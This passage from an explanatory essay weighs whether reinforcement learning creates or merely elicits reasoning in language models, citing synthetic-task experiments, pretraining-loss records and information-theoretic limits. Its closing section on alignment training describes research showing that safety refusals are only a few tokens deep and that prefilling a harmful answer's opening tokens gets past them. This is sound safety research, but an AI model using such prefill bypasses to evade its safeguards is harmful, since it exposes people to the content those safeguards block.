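The 4% figure understates how much the procedure relies on the RL model, which is used at every step. At the other 96% of positions, the program has confirmed that the two models prefer the same token. If the base model always used its most likely token, the rule would reproduce the RL model's greedy output word for word. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) ran the test that way in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, so the exact recovery they report was almost guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues sampled tokens where the models agreed, so their 90.5% is informative, though not very surprising.

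A weak chess player who lets a grandmaster overrule every move the two disagree about will play like a grandmaster, even if they disagree only a few times per game. That wouldn't show that the weak player had the skill all along, because knowing when to step in, and with what move, may be exactly what the grandmaster has learned.

The interventions are therefore easier to interpret when they take less from the RL model:

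| Change to the base model's output | What comes from the RL model | Share of RL's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Power sampling, MATH500, three models | Nothing | 18–27% |
| Selected opening, Olmo-3-7B, MATH500 | Nothing | 109% |
| Selected opening, Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | Nothing | 49% |
| "Alright", Qwen3-4B, AIME | The opening word | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's likeliest token at disagreements | The opening word and the positions | 51% |
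| The RL model's token at disagreements | The opening word, the positions and the tokens | 90.5% |

The objection does not apply to Wang's opening, which is enough to show elicitation for Olmo-3-7B on MATH500. On the AIME, it leaves about half of the gain or more unexplained.

Finding the tokens to change seems easier than choosing their replacements. Akgül and colleagues inserted the RL model's token wherever the base model's uncertainty passed a threshold, without checking whether the two models disagreed. This matched the RL model's performance in one of four pairs of models and improved substantially on the base model in the other three. Zhang and colleagues built a predictor that used only the base model's confidence and the token's position in the text. Given one position where RL had changed the predictions most and one where it had not, the predictor gave the first a higher score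 in up to 98% of cases. However, Meng and colleagues found that an RL method with looser limits also changed tokens about which the base model had been confident.

Choosing the replacement token is harder than choosing where to make the replacement. When Zhang and colleagues used power sampling only at the positions that the predictor selected, their model scored 9.8% on the AIME, no better than before. Akgül and colleagues point out that the RL model's choice is nearly always among the base model's five most likely tokens, and on average is about the second most likely. This is weaker evidence of elicitation than it seems, because a response contains about 250 replacements. If the base model chose each of those tokens 30% of the time, it would make all 250 choices about once in 10¹³¹ attempts. Far fewer of them need to be right, but the ranks of single tokens can't establish that the base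 model can find a solution. Pass@256 is a better guide, and by that measure the base model solved as many AIME problems as the RL model did.

Akgül and colleagues also tried to learn the choices without RL. They sampled a few hundred responses from the base model, marked them right or wrong, and trained the model to prefer the tokens from correct responses at positions where it was uncertain. Training took minutes on one processor, at roughly a thousandth of the cost of RL, and the result matched or beat RL-trained models on mathematics benchmarks. So a model can learn the choices from a single batch of the base model's own attempts, without an RL-trained model to supply them. The method still needs an answer key, unlike power sampling and Wang's search. It also discards any problem the base model never solved in the sample, so it trains only on problems where elicitation is already possible.

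## Experiments where the training data is fully known

Most of the models in the sampling and token-changing studies had been pretrained on a large part of the web. When such a model solves a new kind of problem after RL, it is hard to tell whether it learned the method from RL or from its pretraining data. Some researchers therefore invent tasks that can't have appeared on the web and control what the model learns about them at each stage of training. They can then check whether a solution is new and, in some designs, whether every step in it is valid.

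### Composing string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 short functions that each change a string of characters. They gave the functions meaningless names so that a model couldn't guess what each one did. For example, func_16 deletes adjacent duplicate characters, and func_15 puts each character between « and ».

Training had two stages. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned all 25 functions one at a time. It wrote worked answers with the function's code in view, then trained on the correct answers with the code removed, so it had to memorize what each name meant. In the second, it trained on problems that combined some of the functions. The test problems combined the others.

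In the example question "What is func_15(func_16('aab'))?", the inner function turns aab into ab, and the outer one turns ab into «a»«b». The order matters because applying func_15 first gives «a»«a»«b», which has no matching neighbors for func_16 to delete. After the first stage, the model could usually do either step alone but usually failed when it had to do both, most often because it worked out one function and ignored the other.

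RL rewarded the model only for producing the correct final string, and no demonstration showed it how to use one function's output as the next function's input. The model learned to do this anyway, and it could then combine functions it had never combined in training.

Yuan and colleagues compared RL with *rejection fine-tuning* (RFT), which samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and trains the model on them by next-token prediction.

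| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| RFT on two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

RL that included two-function problems also raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to about 15%. On problems with one or two functions, the RL model's lead over its starting model shrank as the number of samples grew, as in Yue's experiments. With five functions, its lead grew from 4 points at one sample to about 25 points at 1,024. RL therefore gave the model the ability to solve some five-function problems that the starting model couldn't solve in about a thousand samples. The evidence for a new ability is weaker on three-function problems, because the model already got about 5% of them right before RL.

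RL on combined functions also changed the kind of errors the model made. Before it, more than half the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the combination entirely. Afterwards none did, and the most common failure was a mistake in a single function.

A less impressive explanation for this change is that RL may have restored a habit that the first stage had suppressed. Llama had almost certainly seen nested function calls in ordinary code, but the first stage trained it only on questions about one function, which may have taught it to analyze only one function even when a question involved more.

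A transfer test fits either explanation. In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model trained on the basic skills of both Countdown and the string-function task solved about 17% of three-number games. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included two-function problems raised it to 35%, although neither run included Countdown games. A model trained to combine string functions, but never taught the basics of Countdown, failed completely.

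### Finding shortcuts in a rewrite grammar

A model pretrained from scratch has no suppressed behaviors for reinforcement learning to restore. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer only on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. Each of 20 letters can expand into one or more fixed strings, and any of those strings can contract back into its letter. The pretraining data was random chains of single expansions and contractions.

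In the RL stage, the model had to contract a long string to one target letter. In their grammar, nd contracts to q, iq to s, and qs to a. The string ndiq therefore takes three steps:

ndiq → qiq → qs → a

The model could shorten the step-by-step solution in two legal ways that never appeared in its pretraining data. It could replace qiq with a in one step, which Abdulsalam and colleagues call a macro contraction. It could also contract both halves of ndiq at once to get qs, a parallel contraction. On the harder problems, the step-by-step solution didn't fit within the 256-token limit, so the model could succeed only by taking shortcuts. The model earned the reward for any correctly formatted chain that ended in the right letter, even if some of the rewrites were illegal.

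At the two highest levels of difficulty, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, so its average success rate on them was below about 0.01%. After RL, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Early in RL, its successful solutions consisted mostly of single contractions. Macros outnumbered them after about 12,500 training iterations, and by the end most of the macros the model used were ones it had found earlier in training.

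RFT improved faster than RL at first but then stalled. Both methods trained on the model's own attempts at the same problems, so a difference in drift can't explain the gap. RFT also tried plenty of shortcuts, but many of them were illegal. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this by working out how GRPO treats any feature of a response, such as a particular illegal rewrite. Suppose n of the G responses in a group succeed, and the feature appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO makes the feature more likely when

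$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n} > 0$$

and less likely when this difference is negative. Suppose two responses in a group of four succeed, and an illegal rewrite appears in one success and both failures. The difference is 1/2 − 1, so GRPO discourages the rewrite. RFT throws the failures away and copies the successful response whole, including the illegal rewrite. With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction, so the difference comes from learning repeatedly from small batches.

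The token limit makes these results look more dramatic than they are. The pretrained model may have learned every rule that a hard problem needs but run out of tokens before it can apply them. RL taught it to write shorter solutions, and a higher limit might have let the pretrained model solve some of the same problems. However, even when the full solution fit within the limit, the pretrained model solved only 62.5% of the problems in 1,024 attempts.

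Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They replaced the names of the logical operations with arbitrary tokens and used SFT to teach the model to remove one operation at a time. The limit was 128 tokens. This time a solution counted only if every step was valid.

The SFT model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose full solution fit within the limit, but it rarely solved those with longer solutions, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty in only 16 attempts. Each of these solutions used at least one valid macro.

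One macro that the longer problems required reduces "X xor (Y xor Y)" to X, which works because anything xor itself is zero. The GRPO-trained model applied it correctly in all 20 test circuits where it was relevant. The variables differed each time, so the model hadn't just memorized a string. It also handled the closely related "X or (Y xor Y)" in 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never required that form. But it never reduced "(X and Y) or X" to X in 11 opportunities. That rule is a different kind of shortcut because, unlike the others, it doesn't work by spotting a part with a constant value.

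### Practicing only the single steps

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to solve longer problems by practicing only single combinations. They invented four algebraic systems and presented them as navigation, knitting instructions, a cipher machine and a Rubik's cube. In the cipher machine, for example, a state is three letters, and two states are combined by adding alphabet positions, counting A as 0 and wrapping around after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C therefore gives B, D, B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models for 100 steps of GRPO on 12,800 single combinations, then tested them on 800 chains of two to five combinations.

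Of the chains that a starting model had failed 128 times in a row, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and the average success rate among these was about 60%. For the Qwen models and the RL-trained models, the product of the step accuracies predicted success on the whole chain well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. This supports the earlier arithmetic about 100-step tasks, in which small gains per step multiply. But training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

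Yuan's results contradict a simple version of this explanation. RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%. If the accuracies of the steps simply multiplied, the model should have solved about 81% of two-function problems and 73% of three-function ones, but it solved under 25% of the former and almost none of the latter. The most likely reason for the difference is that Wang's chains repeat one familiar kind of operation, much as a long sum repeats addition. A model that already knows how to work through a sum needs only better accuracy on each step, whereas Yuan's model was accurate on single functions but usually failed to combine them.

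Mathematics problems built from separate skills gave results closer to Yuan's. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on isolated skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but that models that had mastered two skills almost always failed problems that needed both.

Training on combinations doesn't always work either. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, had models write programs that transform colored grids, using 119 basic operations. After SFT on only single operations, GRPO produced no successful two-operation programs. Adding 250 two-operation examples to SFT raised pass@64 from zero to 33.6%. RL then added 2.1 points at 64 samples and nothing at 256 or more, and it didn't extend the skill to programs with three or four operations.

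The SFT examples had to require two operations. Flipping a grid both vertically and horizontally, for instance, doesn't, because a single 180-degree rotation gives the same result. With an 8-billion-parameter model, examples that allowed such shortcuts produced a pass@64 of 0.6%, compared with 18.3% for examples that didn't.

*Select and Improve* (2026) gives a similar account of chained problems in modular arithmetic. RL extended a model's skill to chains of three to five parts if SFT had included two-part examples, and brought no improvement without those examples. *Select and Improve* describes this finding as being in tension with Yuan's result.

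The results conflict much less if RL needs some early successes to reinforce. Yuan's model already solved some two-function problems before RL, while Ma and Anand's solved no two-operation tasks after SFT on single operations. But that can't explain why Ma and Anand's models didn't reach three operations after SFT had taught them two. Their task may be harder to extend to more operations. Yuan's questions give the functions and their order, whereas a grid puzzle gives only inputs and outputs, so the model has to find the operations itself. With 119 operations, there are up to about 14,000 ordered pairs and 1.7 million ordered triples.

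### What pretraining has to supply

If RL depends on early successes, the pretraining data should determine what RL can add. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with 100-million-parameter models. They generated school-style word problems, controlled their difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations, and pretrained the models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. An answer counted as correct only if every step was correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

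On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, RL consistently raised pass@128 when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could solve only occasionally. The gain reached 42 percentage points and extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the pretrained model almost always failed. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard didn't have the same effect.

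Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two sides of the dispute. Yue's team tested mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, while studies that found new abilities, such as ProRL, tended to find them on tasks that pretraining covers thinly. This plausibly explains the general pattern, but not why pass@k sometimes fell below the base model's after reinforcement learning, since the models in Zhang's experiments only failed to improve on familiar problems.

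A second experiment varied the share of pretraining data that used a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. The models learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but any problems they saw in the second setting had only two operations. RL then trained the models on both settings. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL didn't transfer the longer reasoning to it. At 1%, transfer worked even for the hardest problems. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 1% is about 100 million tokens.

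Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of computation between RL and mid-training, which here meant more next-token prediction on problems of 11 to 14 operations. Spending 20% on RL gave the best pass@1 on problems of that length, but spending 80% worked better on longer ones. Imitation was therefore the more efficient way to learn the kinds of solutions that the training data could include, and RL was more useful for problems beyond that range.

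The order of steps in the pretraining data can matter as much as their frequency. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained one model on data where contractions tended to follow one another, and another on data with about as many contractions but fewer in a row. The first model discovered macros during RL, while the second did much worse. Neither model had seen a macro during pretraining, but the first had more practice at continuing a reduction once it had started.

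*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them mathematics, and started GRPO from checkpoints along the way to test how early a model can benefit from RL. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from about 2% to 18%. From about 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone beat SFT on pass@1 and matched SFT followed by RL, even though the RL training used no written solutions.

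The earliest results are fragile. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved a lot and others not at all, depending only on the random seed, and the published scores come from the best of four runs. A good run and a bad one could have nearly identical training rewards, so the bad one had probably learned something superficial that didn't work on new questions. Early checkpoints can still learn from their own attempts at easy problems, but on the harder MATH problems RL never caught up with SFT on written solutions, though it added 5 to 10 points at every checkpoint.

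### Whether composition counts as a new ability

Yuan and colleagues count a combination of existing abilities as a new skill if it solves previously unsolvable problems, and they cite psychology research that describes human learning in the same way. The budget definition of creation also counts such combinations as new for the problems that the starting model failed about a thousand times and the trained model solved within a few attempts. A definition that excluded new combinations would be strange, because every mathematical proof combines known rules of inference, so nearly all of mathematics would be excluded too.

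The case against RL adding ability is that it supplied none of the component skills. In Wang's experiment, training only made known operations more reliable, and Wang and colleagues accept that RL may not add new knowledge. In the other experiments, the model needed either occasional successes or pretraining data that already contained short chains of steps.

The new skill may be only partly general. A model that had fully learned to combine functions would be limited only by its accuracy on each one. Yuan's model solved 64% of two-function problems, which is what 80% accuracy per function would give. At that accuracy it should solve 51% of three-function problems, but it solved 27%. Some of the shortfall may come from strings that grow longer with each function, as they do under func_15. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found uneven generalization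 in Countdown too. RL-trained models could build expressions of shapes they hadn't been trained on, but they mastered shallow, balanced ones first and continued to do poorly on one type of lopsided expression.

The two answers are compatible because RL can create the ability to produce a whole solution without creating any of its steps. Finding a new kind of step is harder, and most of the evidence suggests that RL does not do this. The circuit model never found the one rule that worked differently from those it had practiced, and *OMEGA* reports accuracy near zero in most settings on problems that required a new strategy.

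### From artificial tasks to real ones

Several of these models are tiny by current standards, and their tasks are more clearly defined than real work. Someone who writes a proof or fixes a program doesn't choose from a list of 25 functions, and nobody can say exactly which skills the job requires. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The experiments with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B show that the effect also occurs in larger models, but they still used invented tasks.

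The designs also make new combinations of skills easier to observe, because the researchers deliberately left those combinations out of the earlier training data. The web contains worked solutions that combine skills in many ways, so RL on ordinary mathematics has fewer new combinations to teach, and a gain there is more likely to be elicitation. For problems that go beyond what people have written down, the artificial tasks may be a better guide to what RL can do, provided the model already succeeds sometimes.

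The most consistent practical finding for developers is that a model should practice whole tasks as well as their parts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that RL on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. An agent that uses software tools, for example, should practice complete jobs, such as searching a database and then updating a calendar with the result, as well as using each tool separately.

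## Evidence from frontier developers

Experiments on invented tasks can't show how much RL adds to the largest commercial models, whose developers rarely publish measurements of their base models. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released records of *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. Comparing these records with the finished models' benchmark scores gives a rough idea of how much improvement came from pretraining and how much came later.

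### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, the measure Yue and colleagues used, so it is also called log-perplexity (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave loss figures for three models in a post described in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats per token and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 reportedly began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The geometric average probability of the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Because the improvement applies to every token, the drop of 0.15 from GPT-4 to the third model makes a typical 1,000-token file about 10⁶⁵ times as likely. Much of that increase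 comes from predicting variable names and comments, but some of it may be better coverage of correct solutions, which RL needs.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many methods for building AI systems are mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Raschka similarly thinks that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets the model use it. Both views are close to the position that reinforcement learning only elicits ability.

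The link between a loss of 0.76 and new mathematics is weaker evidence for that view than it seems, because OpenAI's later models differ from its earlier ones in their RL as well as their pretraining. The same breakthroughs could therefore be linked to the amount of RL. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

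In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The LessWrong user gw offers an ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once.

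On either reading, OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little for almost three years while its models improved a great deal. Mowshowitz concludes from the small difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The comparison may be flawed because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token could stay level while the model got better at predicting the same text. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

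### Equal loss, unequal ability

Pachocki proposed that developers use pretraining loss to set limits on progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded using evidence from Anthropic's own record. Kaplan agrees that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it doesn't measure anything RL adds.

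The table gives figures from Kaplan's charts as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their losses aren't comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
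| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either model but scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. The Fable models show both patterns. Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points over Fable 5 with almost no change in loss, and Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 points with a much larger change in loss.

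Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to RL. That is probably right, but o3 also uses far more computation on each answer, which makes the effect of RL hard to isolate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the same difficulty for the whole industry. On three of its four measures, progress jumped once when reasoning models arrived and then continued two to three times as fast as before. Epoch AI puts the best reasoning models' progress at 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for other models. But heavier RL, written-out reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months of each other. It may not make sense to separate them completely, because RL is part of how models learn to use long reasoning well.

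Progress sped up on all the measures except WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training hasn't focused on this setup. The other three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, so RL may have contributed less in other areas. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so a change in its trend would be hard to detect.

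None of these comparisons shows whether reinforcement learning added ability or only elicited it. Oat-Zero and DAPO also far outperformed their base models with few samples, but fell behind them with enough samples. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 could also disappear with more samples, or o3 could solve problems that its base model wouldn't solve in a million attempts. To find out, OpenAI would have to sample the base model repeatedly on the same benchmarks, because a loss curve can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

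Loss is also an imperfect measure of the base model itself. Kaplan warns that a developer could make the loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. If regulators limited how low pretraining loss could go, developers might also move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. Abilities learned by imitation would then count as gains from post-training.

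### Improvement at a fixed perplexity

Developers of open-weight models publish the models themselves, so outsiders can measure the loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a post from November 2026, did this for 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov then fitted a formula to their scores on the ECI:

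$$\text{ECI} = a + b \times \text{base model's log-perplexity} + c \times \text{release date}$$

The coefficient c estimates how many points a year models gain when their base models predict text equally well. The estimate was 6.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so the gain at fixed perplexity was 52% of that rate, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

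Ivanov adjusted for differences between tokenizers and used text written after every model's training cutoff. The result was about the same for code, web pages and a third mixture, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's losses fell only because newer models train on more code.

The date coefficient includes the effect of everything that improved over those 18 months except the base model's loss, so 52% is not RL's share of progress. Developers may have trained newer models on the outputs of stronger ones or on material that resembled the benchmarks. Newer models may also have written longer reasoning before answering.

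Better pretraining data could have contributed too, if it taught useful skills without improving predictions on Ivanov's test text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public data and methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. They compared the models by benchmark scores, because loss on one fixed dataset isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different data.

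The estimate may also miss part of what RL contributes. All 19 models were reasoning models, so the initial jump from ordinary to reasoning models is included in the constant a and doesn't affect the 52%. The formula adds the effects of loss and date separately, but they probably interact, since a better base model gives RL more successes to reinforce. In that case some of the progress belongs to both stages, and no division into percentages would be correct. Ivanov says the figure may not apply to the leading closed models, especially if a cap on perplexity pushed all their developers' effort into post-training.

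### Learning to reason without examples

Ivanov's method can't exclude some alternatives to RL, including training on a stronger model's reasoning. Microsoft AI avoided that kind of training for the model described in *MAI-Thinking-1*, which has a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for any one token. The developers pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text and tried to filter out AI-written text. They then mid-trained it on 3.55 trillion tokens, with an emphasis on science, mathematics and code.

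RL then started without any examples of reasoning traces. Scores rose by roughly the same number of points with each doubling of training, and this continued for thousands of steps. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering.

So a model can become a strong reasoner without copying another reasoning model, as Ring-Zero also showed at a similar size. But the model could still have learned from the many worked solutions in human text, and mid-training had concentrated on the subjects with the most of them. Microsoft's progress curves show pass@1, which would rise whether RL created an ability or made an existing one reliable.

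### How much information a reward carries

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers how much RL could teach a model in principle. In pretraining, the model gets information from every token. At the start, this is at most about 16 bits per token, enough to pick one from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits once the model can predict most of the text.

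In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, a whole attempt yields at most one bit. If the model succeeds with probability p, the expected information is

$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail result contains 1 bit of information when the chance of passing is 50%, about 0.08 bits when it is 1%, and about 0.00002 bits when it is one in a million. A reasoning attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an agent's attempt of a million tokens yields at most a millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per unit of computation than pretraining. At 3 bits per token, Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens contain about 11 terabytes of information, while a million pass-or-fail attempts contain at most 125 kilobytes.

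Those 125 kilobytes can't hold much new knowledge of history or chemistry, so a model that knows more after RL of this kind must have learned most of it earlier. The limit restricts new skills much less. Choosing the best of Wang and colleagues' 20 openings takes only about 4.3 bits, but it nearly doubled Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH500. Learning to pass one function's output to the next, as Yuan's model did, may not take much information either. The argument therefore fits the experiments on invented tasks, in which RL combined known steps but added few new ones.

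Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits, that a reward for partial success can carry more than one bit, and that much of the information in pretraining is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment online. He thinks RL succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in great depth while pretraining provides breadth. Microsoft's procedure is consistent with this, since it used RL to train three separate specialists, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. Ord was writing in October 2025, when pretraining seemed to have stalled. OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since then, so newer models may again be gaining breadth as well as depth.

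### What the new proofs show

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

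Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so the model can't have copied a proof from its training data. This refutes the claim that a model trained on human text can only repeat that text. The proof doesn't establish where the ability came from, because several very different explanations are consistent with it.

Pretraining and search might be enough to explain the proof. A policy that perfectly imitated human mathematicians would rarely prove anything important, but it could make more attempts than all of them together, and a proof checker would pick out the one that worked. Alternatively, RL may have taught the model to combine known techniques in ways that its base model would almost never have tried. Human guidance also played some part, according to Alpöge, who says in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he guided the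 approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

The proof almost certainly required some form of checking and correction. If a model made an average of one fatal error per million lines and never fixed any, a 17-million-line proof would be correct about once in 24 million attempts. Lean rejects invalid steps, which the model can then rewrite. This helps explain how a proof can be so long despite compounding error, but a base model could use the same checker as an RL-trained one.

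No developer has published its base models' results on the problems that its finished models solved in 2026. Outsiders have trouble even identifying the base model. For one of OpenAI's mathematical results, gw had to guess from the labels on the loss chart that the solver was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining.

A useful test would give the base model and the finished model the same problems, proof checker and computing budget, with no human help. The base model would first need some SFT, because a model trained only to predict text doesn't reliably operate a proof checker. The SFT examples would have to teach the model to use the checker without teaching it mathematics, or the results would overstate what it learned in pretraining. Testing checkpoints from several points in the RL run would also show whether the model gradually became able to solve hard problems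 as it learned to solve easier ones, or could solve them at a low rate from the start.

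## Alignment training by demonstration

Developers also use imitation to shape how a model behaves. *Alignment training* is further training to make a model act as its developers intend, for example by refusing to help with a burglary or by admitting its own mistakes. Part of it is usually SFT on examples of good conduct, which is behavior cloning with a well-behaved assistant as the expert. The theory of imitation suggests how such training could fail:

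1. Examples constrain the model's behavior in the situations they show.
2. A long task leads the model into situations they don't show.
3. What the model does there depends on how it generalizes, and the loss on the examples doesn't measure that.

Researchers have tested the claims about examples and generalization directly on language models' conduct. The claim about long tasks comes from control theory and robotics, though experiments on language models give it some support. Li's software agents drifted away from their teacher after SFT, and Sinha's models made more mistakes when their text already contained some. But those experiments measured competence, and a model that gets worse at arithmetic doesn't necessarily become less honest.

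The error bounds are hard to apply to a model's conduct. When a single act, such as deleting a customer's records, can ruin a whole task, the relevant bound is the linear one, Hε, where H is the number of actions in the task and ε is the rate at which the model departs from the demonstrator's choices, harmlessly or not. If a model departed once in 10,000 actions, imitation error could ruin at most 10% of its 1,000-action tasks. Real models depart far more often, usually in harmless ways such as choosing another word or opening files in a different order. At one departure per 100 actions, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. It doesn't predict misconduct either, which depends on how the model generalizes from the demonstrations.

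### Selecting a style

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining and that alignment tuning mostly selects which of its existing styles to use with people. Lin and colleagues made a similar case the same year by comparing the token choices of base and tuned models. Both papers apply the elicitation view to conduct. If this view is right, a small amount of alignment training can be enough, but the styles it didn't select are still in the model.

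Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training could be very shallow. They gave models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had safety training, began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model, which had none, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues made the base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening cut the rate for Gemma-7B's base model from 85.4% to 1.0%.

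In ordinary text, a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so a model can learn to appear safe by changing only the first few tokens of its answers. The trained models that Qi and colleagues studied seem to have done this. When given the text of harmful answers, these models assigned token probabilities that differed from those of the base models by far the most at the start.

To see why this matters, split the probability of a harmful answer h to a prompt x into two parts:

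$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\; \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can make the product tiny by reducing only the first factor. If a model starts a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts but continues it 90% of the time, harm appears in 0.09% of responses in an ordinary test, and in 90% when someone supplies the first token. Some developers let users write the beginning of a response, and anyone can do so with an open-weight model. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful response 42.1% of the time.

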